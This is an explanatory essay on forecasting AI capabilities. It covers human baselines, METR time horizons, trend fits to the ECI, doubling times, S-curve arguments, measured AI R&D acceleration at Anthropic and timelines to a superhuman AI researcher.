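The lab's list has no human scores on the tests that best define agentic work, and the calculation gave inconsistent results here. The lab ran it ten times, and six runs gave the results in the table. The other four fit the test scores equally well but placed the human tiers an average of 2.71 units lower on agentic work and 0.71 higher on fluid intelligence. In those runs, AI was about to pass every human tier at agentic work but was still below the average person at puzzles.

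The six-to-four split does not establish a 60% probability, because each run may stay with whichever solution it reaches first. A forecaster who uses these tiers should calculate the crossing date under both solutions. The two dates differ by months for some tiers and by years for others, and only more human testing can narrow the range.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* proposes a scale based on everyone alive instead of a few tiers. If a share *p* of the world's population could answer a question, the question's level is −log₁₀ *p*, so a question that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2. The paper adjusts the base of the logarithm for each skill. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so a language model estimates *p* from the results of school tests and similar studies, allowing for age, education and language. The scale describes the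 human range well but is unsuitable for forecasting beyond it, because even with perfect data it would end just below level 10, where one person in eight billion succeeds.

### Rating tasks by human time

The other approach uses people to measure the tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds at a stated rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR. Their 170 tasks take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. Picking out the right file from a list takes three seconds, for example, and speeding up a trading program takes eight hours. If people take time *t* over a task and *h* is the system's 50% horizon, then:

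chance of success = σ[*β*(log *h* − log *t*)]

The slope *β* measures how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizons in the study were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. A system with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes might therefore complete 80% of 20-minute tasks and 20% of 500-minute tasks.

The time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system can work alone, as people often assume. AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task,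 because a thousand people could share them out.

To get the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. For most of the longer tasks, METR recorded their screens and paid bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours.

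Ignoring failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the average leaves out the people who would have needed longest. The contractors' unfamiliarity with the work has the opposite effect. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to contractors and to the staff who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work for a new freelancer than for an experienced employee.

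### Where the time horizon runs out

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but measuring a long one requires long tasks that people have completed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had measured human times, one fewer than before, and the rest relied on estimates. The new tasks gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes.

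In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Once a system succeeds at nearly all of them, the task length at which it would fail half the time is beyond the longest tasks, so the fitted curve is based on little data near that length.

Adding longer tasks takes many hours of professional work. If half the attempts at a one-month task succeed, getting three successful times takes about six attempts, or 1,000 hours. All the human attempts in the original study came to 2,529 hours. To avoid this, *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates a task's difficulty from AI results and converts that into human time, using tasks that people have already done. This could fill gaps in the existing range with little extra human work. For tasks longer than any that people have timed, the method assumes that the same conversion still holds.

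### Comparing success rates at each length

The time people take to complete a task does not show how often they succeed at it. A system that completes half of all eight-hour tasks is worse than people if they complete 90% of them, but better if they complete only 20%. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes a human-relative horizon, the longest task length at which AI is at least as reliable as people.

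Let *x* be the logarithm of the task's length. Success for both AI and people follows a curve σ(*a* − *bx*), where *a* sets reliability on very short tasks and *b* is the rate at which it falls. The two success rates are equal when *a*_AI − *b*_AI *x* = *a*_H − *b*_H *x*, which gives:

*x* = (*a*_AI − *a*_H) / (*b*_AI − *b*_H)

If AI starts out more reliable but its reliability falls faster, people overtake it at this length. As the two slopes converge, the denominator approaches zero and the horizon grows without limit. If the slopes are equal, AI is ahead at every length.

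In METR's data, people have a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of 0.38, where *x* is the base-2 logarithm of task length in minutes. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes in the version used for this analysis, and people outperformed it on tasks longer than about 4.5 hours, which implies a slope of about 0.57 for GPT-5. The other rows keep the 137-minute horizon and change only the slope.

| AI slope | Success on 15-minute tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Length at which people overtake AI |
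|---|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 86% | 17% | 4.5 hours |
| 0.50 | 83% | 20% | 6.6 hours |
| 0.42 | 79% | 24% | 55 hours |
| 0.40 | 78% | 25% | 1,300 hours |
| 0.39 | 78% | 25% | 770,000 hours |

Between the last two rows, the system's success rates hardly change, but its human-relative horizon grows almost 600-fold. Over the whole table, the horizon rises while the system gets worse at short tasks. Much the same happened with a real model, Claude Opus 4.5. It was less reliable on very short tasks than some earlier models, but its slope was 0.40, close to the human slope of 0.38. Its human-relative horizon came out at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* warns against taking that figure literally.

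The human curve is also in doubt. The people in METR's study had a time horizon of only about an hour and a half, even though they could work on a task for up to eight hours. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low because of how they paid people. Someone stuck on a hard task could earn more by guessing or by giving up and starting another. Other people failed because they lacked the right expertise, and some may have been bored or interrupted. All of this lowers the human success rate, especially on long tasks, but has little effect on the completion times of those who succeeded.

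A model's human-relative horizon depends heavily on the estimate of how often people succeed. METR's curve gives people a 22% chance on a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would succeed half the time, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon falls from 845,000 years to 35.9 minutes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's falls from 440 minutes to 39.4, which puts it slightly ahead.

Comparing success rates is still the right approach. Nobody has shown that people can complete half of the tasks at every length, so a fixed 50% is an arbitrary standard for human level. But the method requires good data on human success rates, which METR did not set out to collect. Until someone collects it, forecasters should treat the human-relative horizon as a reason for caution about the fixed one, and should not extrapolate the human-relative horizon itself.

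### Which horizon counts as human level?

Forecasters who use the fixed horizon must choose a length to represent human ability. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours. They cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people, when both are given a month, would exceed human performance at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. They also note that new employees start to be useful after about a month. However, Ngo compares AI with people who are also given a month, while a one-month horizon means only that AI succeeds at half the tasks that take a month for people who succeed at them.

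*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, required an estimate of the horizon at which an AI would be a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, 30 times faster and in many copies. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) each estimated this horizon, measured at 80% reliability.

| Forecaster | Central estimate | 80% interval |
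|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 work-years |

Lifland estimated that an AI would need to handle real work that takes the best people, given strong incentives, about six months. He then raised the figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and its contractors are slower than the best engineers. Jurkovic gave more weight to the contractors' horizon of about 90 minutes, which suggested that an AI with a fairly short horizon might outperform people at many coding tasks.

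The range from one month to 1,200 years spans almost 14 doublings, and Jurkovic's narrower interval spans eight. These estimates are too wide to predict when AI will reach human-level coding, even if we knew exactly how fast time horizons will grow.

Human-level performance may not correspond to any particular time horizon. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that a good programmer can write both short and long programs, while a poor one can write neither. People manage twenty-year projects by dividing them into stages, learning new skills and changing plans when something fails. For an AI with those abilities, going from one-year tasks to thousand-year tasks might be easier than going from one-minute tasks to one-day tasks. The group's later *AI Futures Model* (2025) still relies on a guess about which horizon corresponds to fully automated coding. It is safer to forecast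 the horizon itself without treating any length as "human level".

### A unit for levels above the best person

None of these human reference points helps describe a system far better than any person. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, uses the gap between the median and the best person as a unit of distance. Its "superintelligent AI researcher" is twice as far above the best researcher at a leading AI company as that researcher is above the company's median. Artificial superintelligence is, at every cognitive task, twice as far above the best professional as that person is above the median of the whole profession.

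The distances are ratios, so the gap doubles on a logarithmic scale:

level = best × (best / median)²

The two forecasters asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best researcher instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times. If the best researcher were also 6.25 times as skilled as the median one, applying that ratio twice would make a superintelligent researcher 6.25², or about 39, times as good as the best person. Adding twice the difference in skill between the median and best researchers to the best researcher's skill would give only 2.7 times.

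Chess ratings provide real data for checking the scale. Suppose that an International Master's rating of 2400 represents the median professional. The gap to the human record of 2882 is 482 points on the Elo scale, which is already logarithmic. Superintelligence at chess would require a rating two gaps above the record, or 2882 + 2 × 482 = 3846. The best program on the Swedish list, at 3586, is about 1.5 gaps above the record, so it would fall 260 points short, although no person has any realistic chance against it.

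The unit is useful because it turns "vastly better" into a number, but its size depends on who belongs to the group. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that skill follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of skill follows a bell curve. On that log scale, the best of 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the median, and the best of a million about 4.9. The same person can therefore be one gap above the median in a company of 100 but only half a gap above it in a profession of a million. The unit also requires a task with enough room to improve on the best humans, so a superintelligence at noughts and crosses, for example, is impossible.

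### Checking a human baseline

All these methods depend on the quality of the human scores. In a 2025 review, Wei and colleagues concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm comparisons between AI and people. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* lists among the problems they found different test questions for people and AI, and missing estimates of uncertainty. Before putting a human mark on a chart, a forecaster can check several things:

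- Who took part, how the researchers recruited them, and whether their qualifications match the label. The lab that built the tiers counted the same Olympiad medallist as a Top Performer in one version and a Domain Expert in the next.
- Whether people and AI answered the same questions under the same scoring rule, with comparable time and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to describe the resources people could use.
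- Whether they had a reason to keep trying. METR's payment scheme shows how bonuses can encourage people to give up.
- Whether the score is an average, a best result or a pooled one. The human mark of 35% on FrontierMath counts every problem that at least one of several teams solved in four and a half hours, so a typical team did worse.
- How many people the score rests on. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, nine people give an average that is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and a hundred people reduce that to 3.

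Many reports leave out even simple details. *HumanVQA* found 49 human baselines for image tests, but only one included the screen resolution, which can determine whether a person can see the answer.

Two reasonable baselines for the same test can differ. Experts who took GPQA Diamond for its creators scored 81.2%, while PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. The difference is about 0.63 in log-odds. On a test with a slope of 1, that is about 15 ECI points, or about a year of recent AI progress. A chart of GPQA results should therefore show expert performance as a band between the two scores, and a forecast should give a range of dates for crossing it.

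## Extending the trend past the human line

Once a chart shows both the AI frontier and a band of human scores, a forecaster can extend the frontier to project future scores. The projection depends on which models are included in the fit, when the data start, what shape the curve has and how much error to allow for, and these choices can move a forecast date by years. The human scores play no part in these choices, because the slope comes from the AI results alone.

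### A straight line through the ECI

The simplest fit is a straight line, score = *a* + *bt*, where *t* is time in years, *a* is the score at the start and *b* is the points gained each year. Least squares, the usual method, picks the *a* and *b* that minimise the total squared distance between the line and the scores. Epoch AI finds that the ECI frontier has risen in a straight line at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

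The line starts at about 137. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, 2.16 years later, so the projection for that date is:

137 + 14 × 2.16 ≈ 167

Fable 5.2 scored 174, according to the 11 November issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. The trend rises 14 points a year, so a seven-point lead put the frontier about half a year ahead of it.

Fitting lines to other sets of models, again using only Epoch AI's scores up to June 2026, shows how much the result depends on which models are included. A record-setter here is a model that scored higher than every earlier one.

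| Models in the fit | Points a year | Projection for 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setters since GPT-4 (March 2023) | 13.6 | 167 |
| Record-setters since September 2024 | 14.2 | 168 |
| Record-setters since GPT-5 (August 2025) | 16.7 | 170 |
| Best non-reasoning models (March 2023 to February 2025) | 6.4 | 146 |

The second row is the 14-point trend before rounding. Moving the start date changes the projection by only three points, but fitting the wrong kind of model lowers it by more than twenty. The first row is also less reliable than it looks. Most of the record-setters are recent, so they determine the slope, and the line puts GPT-4 at 117 when it scored 126. That nine-point miss at one end suggests that a single straight line doesn't fit the whole period.

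The scores since September 2024 fit their own line much better, with a typical miss *s* of about 1.2 points. With *n* = 13 models, the standard 95% range for a new score at time *t* is:

projection ± 2.2*s* × √[1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *t̄*)² / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²]

Here *tᵢ* are the models' release dates and *t̄* is their average, so the range widens as the forecast moves away from the data. For November 2026 the range is 165 to 171, and the actual score was 174. The formula assumes that the rate of progress stays the same and that each model's distance from the trend is independent of the others'. The first assumption had already failed once, and the second is doubtful because record-setters often belong to the same family and share its strengths.

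### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves on four measures of progress. The curves ranged from a constant rate to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, measured how badly it predicted the next six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. Predicting new data is a fairer test than fitting old data, which a flexible curve can always follow closely.

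| Measure | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|
| ECI | yes |
| METR's 50% time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | yes |
| An index built from several mathematics tests | yes |
| An index built from the coding test WeirdML V2 | no |

On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning models and all other models fit the data best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the data support a speed-up but don't establish its exact form.

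WeirdML V2 gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models to work under these constraints, but also notes that the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little data to detect a break in the trend reliably. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A forecaster who expects 14 ECI points a year should therefore not assume that skills software cannot check are improving at the same rate.

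The researchers also repeated the comparison with four definitions of the frontier, and the conclusions held under all of them. The definitions were record-setting models; the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; the best available score on each day; and daily scores that rise steadily between records. The last one guards against mistaking a company's more frequent releases for faster progress.

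The break also helps set the margin of error. Epoch AI's ECI data covered about four years and contained one break. If breaks come once every four years on average, the chance of at least one during a two-year forecast is 1 − e^(−2/4), or 39%. One break is little evidence for estimating a rate, but ignoring breaks would mean assuming the chance is zero.

### How long does a doubling take?

METR's 50% time horizons grow by multiplication, so forecasters fit a straight line to their logarithm. If the horizon is *h* now and doubles every *d* months, then:

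horizon after *t* months = *h* × 2^(*t*/*d*)

months until the horizon reaches *H* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*)

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of a little over five hours. Going from five hours to one working month (167 hours) takes log₂(167/5), or about 5.06, doublings. METR has published several doubling times, which vary with the start date and with whether the fit uses its original tasks or the revised set from January 2026.

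| Data in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Time to one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 16 hours | 35 months |
| Since 2023, original tasks | 165 days | 23 hours | 27 months |
| Since 2023, revised tasks | 131 days | 35 hours | 22 months |
| Since 2024, original tasks | 109 days | 51 hours | 18 months |
| Since 2024, revised tasks | 89 days | 86 hours | 15 months |

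The first row uses METR's rounded figure. The exact fit was 196 days, which gives 18 hours and 33 months.

The start date has the largest effect, but changing the tasks alone moves the third row's date by almost six months. The revised tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's, and both changes make the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better and probably follow a slightly different trend.

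The starting point is also uncertain. If time horizons keep doubling every 131 days, they will reach one working month in 25 months when starting from the lower end of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, or in 16 months from the upper end. Varying the doubling time across its own interval, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of 18 to 27 months. METR gives no interval for the trends since 2024, which use the fewest models.

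METR's May 2026 warning about horizons above 16 hours suggests that the seven-month trend was too slow, because that trend does not reach 16 hours until November. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

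Forecasters also have to choose a level of reliability. A commenter on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* points out that the 80% horizon barely moved after GPT-4, rose quickly as companies expanded reinforcement learning, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. The 50% horizon showed no such slowdown. A forecaster who needs a system to work reliably should fit the 80% data, which gives a later date.

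Horizons on METR's tasks are also much longer than those in daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio stayed at 33, each forecast date would be delayed by about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days per doubling. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, the delay will get longer every year.

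### Three shapes for the same data

All the dates above assume exponential growth, in which each doubling takes as long as the last. One reason to expect this is that the main inputs to AI have grown exponentially. *METR Time Horizons* cites research showing that training compute and time horizons both historically grew three- to fourfold a year. METR's original study also found that an exponential fit its data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that the exponential accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

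The case for faster growth is that long tasks require few skills that shorter ones don't. For people, Lifland and Jurkovic argue, going from one-month to two-month projects is a smaller step than going from one day to two, because planning and correcting mistakes work in much the same way. They are unsure whether this applies to AI, which has so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. In April 2025 they gave probabilities to three shapes. With a first doubling of 131 days, these shapes give the following dates for a working month:

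| Shape | Lifland | Jurkovic | Time to one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% | 18 months |
| Every doubling takes the same time | 45% | 50% | 22 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% | 27 months |

The three shapes differ by only nine months over five doublings, which is less than the effect of the start date. Further out, they have nothing in common. If each doubling is 10% shorter, the time needed for *n* doublings is:

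*d* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

If the time horizon first doubles in 131 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total time never exceeds 1,310 days, however many doublings there are. The horizon would pass every finite length within about three and a half years. That could describe a system able to take on a project of any length, but the 10% figure is a guess, and the date depends heavily on it. At 5%, the date would be about seven years away.

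An S-curve, the shape that scores on a test usually follow, starts out like an exponential and levels off at a maximum. Many technologies have followed this path, and no physical process grows exponentially forever. The difficulty is finding the maximum in advance. If *L* is the maximum, *k* the growth rate and *t₀* the midpoint, the curve is:

*h* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t₀*)))

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term is much larger than 1, so the formula is almost the same as:

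*h* ≈ (*L* × e^(−*kt₀*)) × e^(*kt*)

The early data therefore determine only the product *L* × e^(−*kt₀*). Doubling the maximum and moving the midpoint slightly later gives nearly the same early numbers. The curves below all have a horizon of one hour at year 0 and double every four months at first.

| Year | Maximum of 100 hours | Maximum of 10,000 hours | No maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.95 minutes | 0.94 minutes | 0.94 minutes |
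| −1 | 7.6 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 | 7.5 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 2 | 39 hours | 64 hours | 64 hours |
| 3 | 84 hours | 487 hours | 512 hours |
| 4 | 98 hours | 2,906 hours | 4,096 hours |

METR's estimates for individual models can be wrong by a factor of two. Nobody could tell these curves apart at year 0, and even a year later the difference between 7.5 and 8 hours would be too small to detect given that error.

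A capability curve flattens when something limits further improvement. Human performance is not itself such a limit, as the chess ratings showed, so it is a poor default for the curve's maximum when the data don't show one.

### The argument for a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani refitted METR's data. METR had considered an S-curve and placed its midpoint far in the future, but Ge and colleagues found a midpoint already in the past, on 6 June 2025. They aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, and did not claim to have shown that progress was about to stop.

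Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measures error. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR works with logarithms. In minutes, missing a 170-minute horizon by 10% adds 289 (17²) to the total error. Predicting ten minutes for a model whose real horizon is five adds only 25, although the prediction is wrong by a factor of two. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the last few models. The S-curve's average squared error was 27 on this measure and the exponential's was 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to METR's curve, which was not fitted to minimise errors in minutes.

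The S-curve also implied a low maximum of roughly 200 minutes. Such a curve reaches half its final height at its midpoint, which was mid-2025, when METR's figures put the frontier at about 100 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the newest model in the fit and scored 289 minutes on the same tasks, although its confidence interval included 200. Within six months, METR warned about horizons above 16 hours, which it would have had little reason to do if the frontier had levelled off near three hours.

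Ge and colleagues' second model is more interesting. It treats a system's horizon as a product of two technologies:

horizon = *γ₁* × base ability × (1 + *γ₂* × reasoning ability)

Each ability follows its own S-curve, and *γ₁* and *γ₂* set how much each ability counts. In the fit, base ability reaches its midpoint in November 2024 and reasoning reaches its midpoint in June 2026. On this account, the apparent exponential is a series of S-curves, each taking over as the previous one flattens. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves rises roughly exponentially at first, gains more slowly as each technology matures, and levels off after the last, so growth continues only if someone keeps finding new technologies.

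The forecasts from this model and from METR's exponential stay close until about July 2026 and then diverge. The ECI frontier rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, a pace of about 27 points a year, when the model implied a slowdown. The ECI differs from the measure the model forecasts, and five months is a short test. Still, either reasoning had more room to improve than the fit implied, or something new had begun to drive progress. The general point still holds. An exponential forecast assumes that new methods will keep arriving, and a forecaster should say where they might come from.

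### Adjusting for causes

Compute is the easiest cause to adjust for, because its limits are mostly financial. *METR Time Horizons* argues that continuing to expand compute at the recent pace after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. If *s* is the share of progress that comes from compute growth, then:

new rate = old rate × [1 − *s* + *s* × (ln *G*₂ / ln *G*₁)]

*G*₁ is the old yearly growth factor for compute and *G*₂ is the new one. Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms and more compute each supplied half of AI progress in 2024. If compute growth falls from 3.5-fold a year to twofold, the ratio of logarithms is 0.55, and progress slows from 14 ECI points a year to about 11. Progress could slow more than this, because researchers also need compute to test new algorithms.

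A new training method can raise the level of a trend without permanently raising its slope. When reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase it tenfold a year for two years. By then it uses the whole budget and can grow only as fast as the budget does. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that this would slow progress in 2026 or 2027 and return the doubling time to seven months. Models would keep their earlier gains, and two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven leaves horizons about ten times longer. A forecaster who accepts the argument should start from the current score and use the older slope. But by November 2026, the slowdown had not appeared in the ECI.

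The third cause works in the opposite direction and could make a constant rate too low, because AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that research output need not have grown as much, since coding is only part of the job. He still concludes that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree. Staff output is only indirect evidence about the pace of AI progress. Even doubling each researcher's output would not double that pace, because experiments also need compute.

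### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace directly. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks at the company examining internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The main measurement was the growth of scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates:

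| Estimate | Growth since October 2025 compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across different ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its old pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

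METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The 1.4 figure is more relevant for forecasting the whole frontier, although a company that is pulling ahead will increasingly set the frontier by itself.

According to METR, Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information to withhold most of the material METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, only access and free use of their models. This makes METR's judgement more credible than Anthropic's own would be, but readers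 still can't check it against the withheld material.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI caused the speed-up (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024). The industry's speed-up in 2024 came from OpenAI, because Anthropic's models did not accelerate until late 2025, when they sped up by about the same amount. If each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Scores published by Epoch AI show the later speed-up. The score of Anthropic's best model rose from 130 in June 2024 to 147 in September 2025, or 13 points a year, and then to 162.5 by June 2026, or 22 points a year.

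Part of the rise may also be a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the data well. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on a training method, its pace should settle at the new rate. If AI research assistance is responsible, the pace should keep rising, and other companies that use AI in the same way should speed up too. Another year of scores would distinguish between these explanations much better than another analysis of the old scores.

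### Letting the speed-up compound

On 6 November, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, pointed out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the "if". Suppose progress runs at twice its old pace today. An amount of progress that would once have taken ten years then takes:

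- 5 years, if the pace stays at double;
- 3.6 years, if the pace doubles again over those ten old years of progress;
- 1.4 years, if it doubles after every two old years of progress.

All three cases are compatible with METR's estimate of the current pace. They differ in how strongly each improvement in AI speeds up the next, which a single measurement cannot show. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes the first case less likely but doesn't establish either of the others.

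AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, changed its forecast within a week of METR's assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with AI's help, progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR's figures imply roughly the same speed-up, since 80% of an increase of 0.9 is about 0.7. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the group's most aggressive forecast, had used a model that gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

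Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means roughly an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Every forecaster in the group now expects one in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

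| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Existing model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight line through AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extra research speed gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
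| Employees' own reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |

Several of the methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's reports about its own work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. The first method is the weakest. It keeps only the simulations that match the new evidence, which is sound if the model is basically right, but the model assigned that evidence less than a 4% probability and may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues examine that possibility and reach no firm conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining simulations gave a later date.

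METR's assessment deserved a large revision, but one estimate with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 does not justify much confidence in a particular year. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, there is little reason for the revision.

### A range for the ECI

The table below combines these adjustments to forecast the ECI for November 2028. Each row starts from Fable 5.2's score of 174. Starting from the trend line instead would lower every score by seven points, which is right only if the newest model's lead is a fluke. The last column gives the date when the ECI would reach about 191, which is roughly equivalent to the highest human tier, Top Performers.

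| Assumption | Points a year | Score in November 2028 | Reaches 191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the pace of non-reasoning models | 6 | 186 | September 2029 |
| Trend since 2024, with slower compute growth | 11 | 196 | mid-2028 |
| Trend since 2024 | 14 | 202 | January 2028 |
| 1.4 times that trend | 20 | 214 | September 2027 |
| 1.9 times that trend | 27 | 228 | June 2027 |

The last two rows are approximate, because METR measured its ratios on Anthropic's version of the index and against a slightly different period. A central forecast of about 20 points a year seems reasonable. The frontier was already ahead of the 14-point trend, and METR's figure for all developers also suggests a faster pace, but the fastest row relies on a single company. An 80% range of roughly 185 to 235 allows for a return to the old pace at the low end and some compounding at the high end. The mark at 191 comes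 from only two people's scores, so the dates in the last column are rougher than the scores. All five lines continue past 191 without bending, because none of the causes that might slow progress takes effect at that level.

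## From a projected score to what the system can do

A central forecast of 20 ECI points a year would put the frontier at about 214 in November 2028. An employer can't tell from that score which jobs it could hand over to AI, nor can a government tell which dangers to prepare for. The forecaster still has to work out how scores relate to finished work, how fast the system would run and how many copies of it there would be.

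### Long jobs and small errors

Suppose a job has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent:

chance of finishing the job = *p*ⁿ

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step finishes a 100-step job 37% of the time. At 99.9% reliability, it finishes 90% of the time. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises the score by less than one percentage point, which few people would notice.

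| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half the jobs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | almost never | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

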